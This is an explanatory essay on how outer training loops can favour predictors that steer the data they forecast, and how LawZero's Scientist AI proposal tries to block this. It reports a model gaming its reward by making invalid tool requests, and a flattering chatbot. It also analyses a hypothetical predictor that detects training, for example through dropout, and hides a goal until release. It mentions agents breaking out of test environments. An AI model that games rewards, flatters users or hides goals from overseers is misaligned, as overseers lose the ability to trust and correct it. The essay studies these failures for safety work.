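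A short interval gives gradient descent less time to undo the copying. At the same learning rate, a forecast of 0.6 falls on average to 0.48 after one step and to 0.06 after ten. The outer loop can also preserve a high forecast by selecting predictors that learn slowly. At a learning rate of 0.001, the forecast takes about 90 steps to fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

### Why a one-step interval can be enough

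The learners steered even when the outer loop scored and copied them after every step. Unlike gradient descent, such a loop can select for the effects of earlier forecasts, because even one step's loss reflects the learner's previous forecast. A learner whose second forecast is above 0.5 now probably had one above 0.5 a step earlier, so its first number is now 0 and its score is good.

Population-based training with a one-step interval also led learners to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma test, where cooperating lowers reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. Krueger and colleagues give an example in which five learners all cooperate until one switches to defecting, with no gradient steps in between. The table continues this example, with the worst learner copying the best after every step.

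| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, earns 0.5 | Cooperates, earns 0 | Cooperate, earn 0 | 2 copies 1 |
| 2 | Defects, earns −0.5 | Defects, earns 0.5 | Cooperate, earn 0 | 1 copies 2 |
| 3 | Defects, earns −0.5 | Defects, earns −0.5 | Cooperate, earn 0 | 1 copies a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, earns −1 | Defects, earns −0.5 | Cooperate, earn 0 | 1 copies a cooperator |
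| 5 | Cooperates, earns 0 | Defects, earns −0.5 | Cooperate, earn 0 | 2 copies a cooperator |

Defection spreads to one other learner while the first defector still benefits from earlier cooperation. Once their own defections lower their scores, both defectors score worse than the cooperators, and the outer loop removes them. Learner 2 earns −1 at the sixth step for cooperating after a defection, but it can only copy another cooperator. From the seventh step, all five learners earn 0 again.

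Krueger and colleagues ran a control to separate this effect from the effect of a longer horizon. They replaced population-based training with a REINFORCE outer loop, which adjusted the parameters to increase the total reward over the last T steps. In the prisoner's dilemma test, this loop produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1.

The rewards explain why one step is too few. Over T steps, each cooperation costs 0.5, and every cooperation except the last also brings 1 within the interval. If the previous action is the same in both cases, always cooperating changes the total, relative to always defecting, by

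(T − 1) − 0.5T = 0.5T − 1

This is −0.5 for one step, 0 for two steps and 4 for ten. The loss at the edge of the interval resembles the missing data term at the start of each window in backpropagation through time.

At T = 1, the REINFORCE loop favours defection because, like the one-parameter learner, it compares actions drawn from a single policy. Population-based training compares learners with different histories, so a cooperator's score includes the benefit of its own earlier cooperation, a flaw shared by the Q-learner's pooled averages. An outer loop can therefore reveal the incentive either by adding up later rewards or by comparing learners whose past behaviour differs.

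### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user visits, a small neural network predicts which article the user will click, and the site puts an article drawn from those predictions at the top. The user then clicks according to their interests. Users become more interested in the top article's topic, and if the article interested them, users of their type become more likely to return. The network can therefore change both who visits and what visitors like.

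The experiment trained 20 networks in parallel, each with its own copy of the site, and ran 20 trials with and without population-based training. The outer loop compared the networks' accuracy every ten steps and copied the parameters of the best performers. It did not tune any settings, so any difference between the two conditions came from selecting parameters.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the user base shifted faster, and users' interests changed both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly all the visitors.

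Faster learning alone could cause larger shifts, since a more accurate network shows people more articles they like. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared the shifts at equal levels of accuracy. Networks trained with the outer loop caused larger shifts than networks trained without it above about 60% accuracy, and smaller shifts below that level. They concluded that only networks that performed fairly well could exploit the incentive.

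This comparison does not fully separate good prediction from drift, because a narrower user base is easier to predict. It also does not establish that the networks gave up present accuracy for later gains, as the learners in the two-target test did. The simulation includes drift by design, and the results held only when users started out roughly evenly divided among types and the user base changed faster than individual interests. The simulation is evidence that selection can amplify an existing feedback loop, but it cannot show how large the effect would be on a real news site.

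### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. The developer runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. A learner that makes its environment easier to predict therefore passes the benefit to a competitor.

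In the two-target test, suppose a steering learner, which forecasts 0.51 for the second number, swaps environments with an accurate learner after every step. The steering learner enters an environment where the first number still varies, so its expected loss is 2.26, while the accurate learner enters one where the first number is 0 and has an expected loss of 1. Without swapping, the steering learner's expected loss would be 1.26 and the accurate learner's would be 2. Swapping reverses the ranking without changing the forecasts, the loss function or the effect of the forecasts on the environment.

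Context swapping reduced steering to nearly the level of plain gradient descent in both simple tests. In the prisoner's dilemma test, however, a population of ten with a one-step interval still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping did not noticeably reduce the speed or size of the shifts in the news simulation. All 20 copies of the site began with the same users, but each copy changed in response to its own recommendations. The best predictions for one copy could then be wrong for another, so Krueger and colleagues consider swapping unsuitable for this simulation. When they used it without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning.

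The method is also harder for a real forecaster to use, because it assumes that the copies do not influence one another, and an agency that forecasts a national market has only one market for all its copies. It could let different versions publish on alternate days, but if the effect of a forecast lasted several days, a version could still benefit from its own earlier influence.

### Early stopping, settings and checkpoints

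Developers who never use population-based training still choose among models. With early stopping, they end training once the score on a held-out validation set stops improving. The model can influence that set if developers refresh it from a live system that uses the model, but not if they collected it in advance.

Suppose the agency starts with a forecast of 0.8 and trains with a step size of 0.1, using averages over many days.

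| Forecast | Loss in the market it produces | Loss on a record from days when the agency published 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.840 | 1.640 |
| 0.64 | 0.770 | 1.410 |
| 0.512 | 0.750 | 1.262 |
| 0.410 | 0.758 | 1.168 |
| 0.328 | 0.780 | 1.107 |

If the agency stops when its live loss stops falling, it keeps a forecast of 0.512, close to the optimum for steering. The loss on the stored record keeps falling until the forecast reaches 0. Every gradient step in the table moves towards the accurate forecast, but the stopping rule determines how many steps the agency takes.

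Choosing a checkpoint after training has the same effect. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at some point in a run. The agency could train to 0, look up the live loss of every checkpoint, and go back to 0.512.

A hyperparameter search can reward steering without comparing different starting forecasts. Suppose two runs start at 0.5, one with a learning rate of 0.1 and the other with 0.001. After ten steps, the forecasts average 0.05 and 0.49, and the live losses are 0.95 and 0.75. The search selects the slower rate because that rate preserved an inaccurate forecast. Similarly, a search over window lengths for backpropagation through time would select ten days over one, because the longer window led to a lower average daily loss. The developer would then be using a training method whose own gradient rewards steering.

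Scoring every candidate on the same stored data prevents these results, because no candidate gets credit for making the data less variable, but it can favour the model that was in use when the data were collected. Suppose a newspaper has been forecasting a 90% chance of a bank run, and its forecasts have caused runs to happen 90% of the time. On that stored data, a forecast of 90% has an expected squared error of 0.09 and a forecast of 10% has one of 0.73, although the two do equally well on the data they produce themselves.

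### Automated tuning and live tests in 2025 and 2026

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained groups of eight models by reinforcement learning on puzzles, mathematics, programming and software use. A model that fell far behind the best one copied a stronger model's parameters, while a model with a smaller gap only had its settings changed. The researchers compared this method with eight independent runs that had the same computing budget.

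With carefully tuned starting settings, the independent runs averaged 75.4% accuracy on the puzzles and the population averaged 77.6%. With poor starting settings, the independent runs averaged 40.9% and the population averaged 76.4%. Copying without changing the settings reached 70.1% from the same poor start, so selecting among parameters accounted for most of the recovery. In another experiment, fresh runs that used the population's final settings did better than the original runs but did not match the population.

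Xu and colleagues used a fixed validation set to choose models and a separate test set to report results. The models could not change the validation puzzles, so this outer loop did not select for influencing later data. But the procedure requires only a score, so a developer could replace the validation set with live results from users and leave the rest unchanged.

Other systems use AI agents for tuning, which read the results of a training run and decide what to change. Xu and colleagues tried such an agent in early experiments and found it fragile and sensitive to its instructions. Automated tuning also makes it easier to overlook where a score came from, because no person has to look at the data before the next run.

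Companies often compare models with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies tests in which both versions train on all users' data, so each learns partly from data the other produced. One solution is to train each version only on data from its own users. Brennan and colleagues argue that a test should measure an algorithm's feedback on itself and suppress feedback between algorithms. This is sensible for a company that wants to know how a version would perform if every user had it. It also means that the results of a better test include more of each version's effect on its own training data.

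Shared data can make the test favour the wrong version. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses a greedy algorithm, which always recommends whatever has done best so far. When it runs alone, it can get stuck on an inferior option indefinitely. In a shared test, it learns from the other algorithm's exploration without having to explore itself, and can look better than an algorithm that would outperform it if each ran alone. Context swapping carries a similar risk, because an algorithm no longer benefits from giving up immediate reward to improve its later situation, whether by manipulation or useful exploration. As a check, Li and colleagues suggest gradually giving the apparent winner more users. If overall performance then falls, the test has probably ranked the two algorithms the wrong way round.

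Live tests also influence which chatbots companies release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too agreeable. OpenAI later said that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that A/B tests had suggested users liked the model. Those users had talked to the updated model, so their approval could reflect flattery as well as better answers. This is only weak evidence for steering by an outer loop, because OpenAI attributes the problem to changes in the training rewards, and flattery can raise approval of the current answer without making any later data easier to predict.

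*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor collects users' responses to its model, trains on them and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Cursor runs a set of evaluations that each checkpoint must pass before release, and uses A/B tests to measure results such as how often the model's edits remain in users' code.

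Cursor's training initially discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. The company fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. This happened in reinforcement learning, but an outer loop that discarded such examples when scoring models would favour the same behaviour. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and the two are equally common. Its success rate is 55%. If it made invalid requests on every hard task, only the easy tasks would be scored, and its recorded rate would rise to 90%.

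A developer who ignored live results would miss some harms. On stored prices, the agency's forecast of 0 looks best, and the developer would need live data to see that the market is twice as variable as it would be under a forecast of 0.5. Withdrawing a forecaster for that reason is also a choice based on its consequences, and the Scientist AI proposal rules out choosing checkpoints that way.

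## The Scientist AI proposal

Scientist AI is the main project of LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The core of the design is a predictor whose training gives it no incentive to influence the events it forecasts. Bengio and colleagues specify the conditions this training must meet but leave the algorithm to later work. They support the proposal with definitions, proofs and plausibility arguments, and report no experiments.

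### The predictor and the code around it

The predictor answers queries of the form "how probable is y, given x?", where x and y are statements about the world. Its target is a Bayesian posterior. This starts from a prior P₀, which assigns probabilities before any data arrive, and conditions it on a fixed dataset Dₙ of n records:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The trained predictor, Q, approximates Pₙ. The prior and the data determine the correct answer to every query, even if the event itself remains uncertain.

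Before training, software turns raw sources into records of what someone measured or said. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026, *AI Safety*), a company's claim that its product is safe becomes a record that the company said so on a certain date. The predictor treats whether the product is safe as a separate question. The aim is a predictor that explains human text instead of continuing it, which should make it less likely to copy the goals people express in that text. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for a record, and the predictor estimates how likely they are.

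Separate code, called the scaffold, releases or withholds each answer. It can query the predictor for the probability of a specified harm in each case. It then converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. For example, an answer that raised the probability of harm from 1% to 2% would raise the log-odds by 0.70, so the scaffold would withhold it at a threshold of 0.5.

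The scaffold also deals with forecasts that affect their own outcome. In the newspaper example, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would each be accurate if published. The scaffold could release the 10% forecast because it is predicted to cause the least harm. This choice depends on consequences, but it follows written rules that people can audit, and the predictor does not learn from it.

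Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for picking among self-consistent answers. He proposes reporting a set of probabilities determined by a fixed mathematical rule. Under a mild assumption, this set is the range between the probability with no forecast and the self-consistent value that repeated forecasting would reach. If the chance of a run were 30% with no forecast, the newspaper would report 10% to 30%. A variant that includes every self-consistent forecast would give 10% to 90%, which is more even-handed but of little use to a depositor. Heitzig presents the method as a complement to Scientist AI, and notes that the scaffold is designed to release a single answer.

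### What each training rule blocks

The main training rules correspond closely to the failures in the earlier set-ups.

| Rule | Failure it blocks |
|---|---|
| Each run trains on a fixed dataset (Remark 3.31) | Outputs that change later examples within the same run |
| No signal flows back through released predictions (Requirement 3.28) | Credit for steering through a simulator or a learned world model |
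| The posterior is the only minimum of the loss (Requirement 3.34) | Selection rules that reward dishonest reports |
| No update or checkpoint choice depends on the consequences of release (Requirement 3.36) | Filters that keep outputs for their effects, and outer loops that score models on data they influenced |
| The loss and the updates treat equivalent futures alike (Requirement 5.4) | A preference for one outcome over an equivalent one, even if the training code does not state it openly |
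| Losses on future forecasts do not alter conclusions about the past (Remark 5.8) | Beliefs that training distorts to make forecasting easier |

Requirement 3.28 also requires the predictor to treat its own released forecasts as interventions, meaning values set from outside the model. A reader who sees a 90% forecast of a bank run might infer that the newspaper has seen bad accounts. From its own forecast, the predictor may conclude that the forecast will cause withdrawals, but not that the bank was already weak. When training simulates such effects, no signal may return through the forecast to the predictor. This rule has the same effect as the stop-gradient in the market agency's simulator, but it also excludes score-function estimates because it covers every kind of signal.

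Requirement 3.34 excludes the loss that rewarded misreported uncertainty in the example with two experiments.

Requirement 3.36 covers predicted consequences as well as observed ones. The scaffold may use the predictor's harm estimates to withhold an answer, but a developer may not use them to train the predictor or to choose a checkpoint.

Remark 5.8 offers one way to satisfy Requirement 3.36. It splits the loss into two parts, with a stop-gradient (sg) between them:

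J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Suppose a coin-tossing machine either always lands heads or is fair, and the records support a 60% probability that it always lands heads. Let p be the predictor's probability that it always lands heads, and let the past loss be (p − 0.6)². The predictor also forecasts tosses that it simulates from its own beliefs. These tosses land heads with probability (1 + p)/2, so the best forecast has an expected squared error of (1 − p²)/4. If training minimises the sum of the two losses without a stop-gradient, p settles at 0.8, because raising p makes the simulated tosses easier to forecast. With the stop-gradient, p stays at 0.6. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether this construction also satisfies the formal invariance in Requirement 5.4.

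That invariance is a test for preferences that a reader of the training code might miss. Take any rearrangement σ of possible worlds that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. An example is swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss next year. Applying σ to a predictor gives a mirror version, which answers each query as the original answers the rearranged query:

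(σQ)(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

A predictor is consequence-invariant if Q = σQ for every such σ. A loss is invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), and a training process is invariant if it treats Q and σQ symmetrically at every update. For the fair coin, a predictor that gives heads a 60% probability has a mirror version that gives heads 40%. The squared distance from the correct 50% is 0.01 for both, so this loss is invariant. A loss with a bonus for making heads more likely would have different values for the two predictors, so it would not be invariant.

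The posterior is invariant under σ because the data belong to the past, which σ does not change, and σ preserves all the prior probabilities from which the posterior follows. Under Requirement 5.4, only the loss and the training process must be invariant, since an imperfect predictor will break some symmetries through random errors. Bengio and colleagues call this a strong requirement that is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour.

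### Steering a random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the invariance with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. The system publishes a probability that the next step will be to the right. If this probability is between 25% and 75%, the marker then moves right with that probability. (The inequality in the printed formula is reversed, but the rest of the example assumes this rule.) Any forecast in this range is accurate, so accuracy does not determine which one to publish. A predictor could guide the marker to +10 while keeping every forecast accurate, by forecasting 75% when the marker is to the left of +10 and 25% when it is to the right. Starting from 0, the marker would reach +10 after 20 moves on average.

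The relevant symmetry is a mirror that swaps left and right, for the marker's movements and for the published forecasts. It preserves the prior if every forecast the system might publish is equally likely beforehand. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

where z is the marker's position. A forecast of 75% at +5 requires a forecast of 25% at −5.

| Forecasting policy | Forecast at −5 | Forecast at +5 | Does the mirror symmetry allow it? |
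|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards +10 | 75% | 75% | No |
| Steer towards 0 | 75% | 25% | Yes |
| Steer away from 0 | 25% | 75% | Yes |
| Do not steer | 50% | 50% | Yes |

The invariance rules out steering towards +10 because any pull towards +10 on one side requires an equal pull towards −10 on the other. Bengio and colleagues point out that it does not rule out steering towards a target that the symmetry leaves unchanged, such as 0.

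Steering away from 0 also passes the mirror test, and it makes the marker easier to predict. A calibrated 75% forecast has an expected squared error of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for a calibrated 50% forecast. A loss that rewarded predictable walks would pass the test too, because steps to the left are as predictable as steps to the right. In this example, Requirement 3.36 blocks such a loss by forbidding any reward for the effects of released answers.

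More symmetries give more protection. In another version, the marker moves around a circle from a random starting point, so every rotation is a symmetry. An invariant predictor must give the same forecast at every position, so it cannot guide the marker to any particular one. Rotations alone allow a forecast of 75% everywhere, but adding the mirror symmetry leaves only 50%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many symmetries exist and whether the system's queries can express them, but they do not analyse this.

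Real situations have fewer symmetries. A prior might treat a rise and a fall in price as equivalent, and invariant training could then favour neither. But it would rarely treat a calm market and a turbulent one as equivalent, since past prices usually make one more likely. The formal invariance is therefore weakest for the preference at issue here, which is for data that are easy to predict.

### Three retrainings of a laboratory's predictor

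All these rules apply to one training run. People may later observe the effects of a released prediction and add those effects to a larger dataset for the next run. LawZero expects Scientist AI to generate hypotheses for researchers (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026), so its answers would influence which experiments they run.

Suppose the solar-cell laboratory uses such a predictor. Material A averages 12% efficiency with little variation, and material B averages 15% with a variance of 9. The first dataset has two measurements of each material, and B's happen to be low, at 9% and 14%. After each training run, the scaffold orders ten cells of the material with the higher forecast and one of the other. For simplicity, the predictor's forecast for each material is the average of that material's recorded measurements, and every new cell's measured efficiency equals its material's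 true average.

| Training run | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Cells ordered next | Expected squared error on a batch like this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 11.5 | 10 of A, 1 of B | 21 |
| First retraining | 12 | 12.7 | 1 of A, 10 of B | 144 |
| Second retraining | 12 | 14.5 | 1 of A, 10 of B | 93 |
| Third retraining | 12 | 14.7 | 1 of A, 10 of B | 91 |

The predictor influenced its data at every stage but did not steer it towards being easier to predict. Its forecasts improved even though the data became more than four times as hard to predict. The argument about per-example gradients therefore holds across runs if each run starts afresh, trains on all the records and follows the rules. Selection could still occur between runs in several places.

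The laboratory's ordering rule is fixed, so it does not respond to how predictable the results are. If the laboratory instead trains a component to choose experiments, whether that component favours predictable results depends on how it is scored. Bengio and colleagues say that a learned component for choosing tool calls should count an improvement in the predictor's loss, J, as success. Their J measures distance from the posterior, so a perfect forecast scores zero for both materials, however noisy the cells are. The same forecast would have a squared error of 0.01 for A and 9 for B, so scoring by squared error would favour A. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for open questions, so developers would have to estimate J, and an estimate based on raw prediction error would again favour data that is easy to predict.

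*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that proposes hypotheses and a neutral estimator that evaluates them. If developers trained the generator on its own confirmed hypotheses, it would learn to propose safe ones that are likely to be confirmed, as in the earlier example of filtered self-training. This is because training on a confirmed hypothesis rewards the generator for proposing it, while for the predictor the hypothesis is just an ordinary record of the world.

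Discarding low measurements of B from the records would bias the forecast of B upwards. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody curate the data to produce a particular effect, and they leave deliberate attacks of this kind out of scope. An online critic of an earlier version of the proposal worried instead that the system could store information for itself through its effects on the world, which would return as data in the next round. A later run could read this information even though the predictor keeps no memory between queries, but training would not reward the predictor for leaving it.

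To save computing time, a developer might start each training run from the previous predictor's parameters instead of random ones. Any steering that had appeared by chance would then carry over, and the new run would have to remove it.

Suppose the laboratory's managers keep two predictors after the third retraining, one that forecasts 15 for B and one that forecasts 11. If they compared both on the same stored measurements, the accurate one would do better, as it did for the market agency. If they instead compared each predictor's errors on the batches it led the laboratory to order, the inaccurate one would do better, with an expected squared error of about 25 against 90.

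Requirement 3.36 forbids this comparison as part of a training process. Bengio and colleagues also say in their introduction that deployment outcomes should not shape the selection of future predictors. An organisation would find that hard to follow in full. If a predictor's answers contributed to an accident, its operators would probably withdraw it and change how they trained the next one. Both decisions are sensible, but they select predictors by their consequences. The developers could reduce the effect by using incidents only to decide whether to stop, and stored data to decide what to deploy next.

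### Goals that training did not reward

A predictor might also acquire a goal concerning future data even if no part of training rewards it. Such a predictor could plan to make the world easier to predict, but recognise when it is in training and answer accurately until its release. Its training loss would equal that of an honest predictor, so gradient descent would have no signal to remove the goal. In online discussions, people who take this possibility seriously argue that planning is a general skill and that hard prediction problems favour general skills. A capable planner might also work out how to influence its data on the first attempt, without practice during training.

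Such a predictor would need some way to recognise training. Researchers at LawZero have discussed one possible signal, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Developers sometimes use dropout during training but not afterwards. A model that could detect it in its own processing could tell training from later use, whatever the data looked like.

The main counterargument is that gradient descent would have to reach this predictor through less competent versions. Suppose an early version mistakes training for deployment in 1% of cases and then shifts an otherwise accurate forecast by 0.2. This adds only 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004 to its average squared error, but every such mistake produces a gradient against it. Not planning is also simpler than planning and hiding it. A model that behaves well only in training could do anything afterwards, including crash, so good training behaviour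 is no evidence for this particular goal. Much depends on whether the predictor starts steering before it can reliably recognise training. If it does, the gradient should weaken the steering, but if recognition comes first, a goal could survive without reducing accuracy.

Bengio and colleagues reply with a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the scaffold's safety check, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit. They sort predictors into narrow bands by their loss and define two quantities:

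- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at the start of training, when the parameters are random.
- C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The proof applies these limits within each band and averages over the bands. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

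Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgements for each user. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

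A learned goal would make the errors dependent. If one predictor in a million had a goal that produced all 10,000 errors, R would be at least one in a million. In its more detailed argument, the paper treats each query as a separate dimension in which predictors can vary. But a neural network answers every query with the same parameters, so related errors tend to occur together. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors commonly vary.

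The limit on C is an assumption too. The argument is that C should be small because no training signal points towards dangerous predictors. But if planning helps a model predict, training could favour planners for their accuracy and increase the dangerous share without rewarding any plan. The proposal suggests comparing predictors with similar losses to see whether gradients or other quantities visible to the training process distinguish the dangerous ones, and searching for dangerous predictors within a narrow band of losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Random networks almost never reach the low losses of a finished predictor, so sampling them reveals little about the bands that matter most.

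The same quantities give a rough measure of the danger from people choosing among predictors. Keeping the best of four can at most quadruple the chance of getting a dangerous one, and three such rounds, each building on the last winner, can multiply it by up to 64. An automated search that kept the best of 1,000 versions 20 times in a row could multiply it by up to 10⁶⁰. Occasional human choices would therefore matter little if dangerous predictors were as rare as the illustration suggests, but could matter a great deal if R were one in a million.

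The argument also assumes that the exact posterior would be safe to use with the scaffold's check. This assumption could fail, because many small risks could each pass the check and still add up. For example, 100 releases that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.04 would together raise a 0.1% chance of harm to about 5%. For readers who reject the limit on C, Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result, which assumes only that the exact posterior is safe in this way and that the predictor converges on it. This result covers the end point of training, not the imperfect predictors along the way.

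Even if every assumption holds, the bound covers only serious harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. A predictor can steer the solar-cell laboratory with a single wrong number, by forecasting 11 instead of 15 for material B. Predictors that do this could be common without contradicting the theorem. The protection against them comes from the loss, which penalises the wrong forecast, and from the rules that keep later benefits out of training.

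Newer work from LawZero relies less on the predictor alone. After several incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments or attacked real systems, Lu and Bengio proposed combining the predictor with independent checks, limits on what agents can access, and monitoring that the agents cannot see. These safeguards could catch harmful actions that the predictor had wrongly judged safe. Lu and Bengio also proposed collecting records of decisions, incidents and outcomes for "continuing improvement". If developers used those records to choose the next predictor, they would select it partly by the consequences of earlier predictors' answers.
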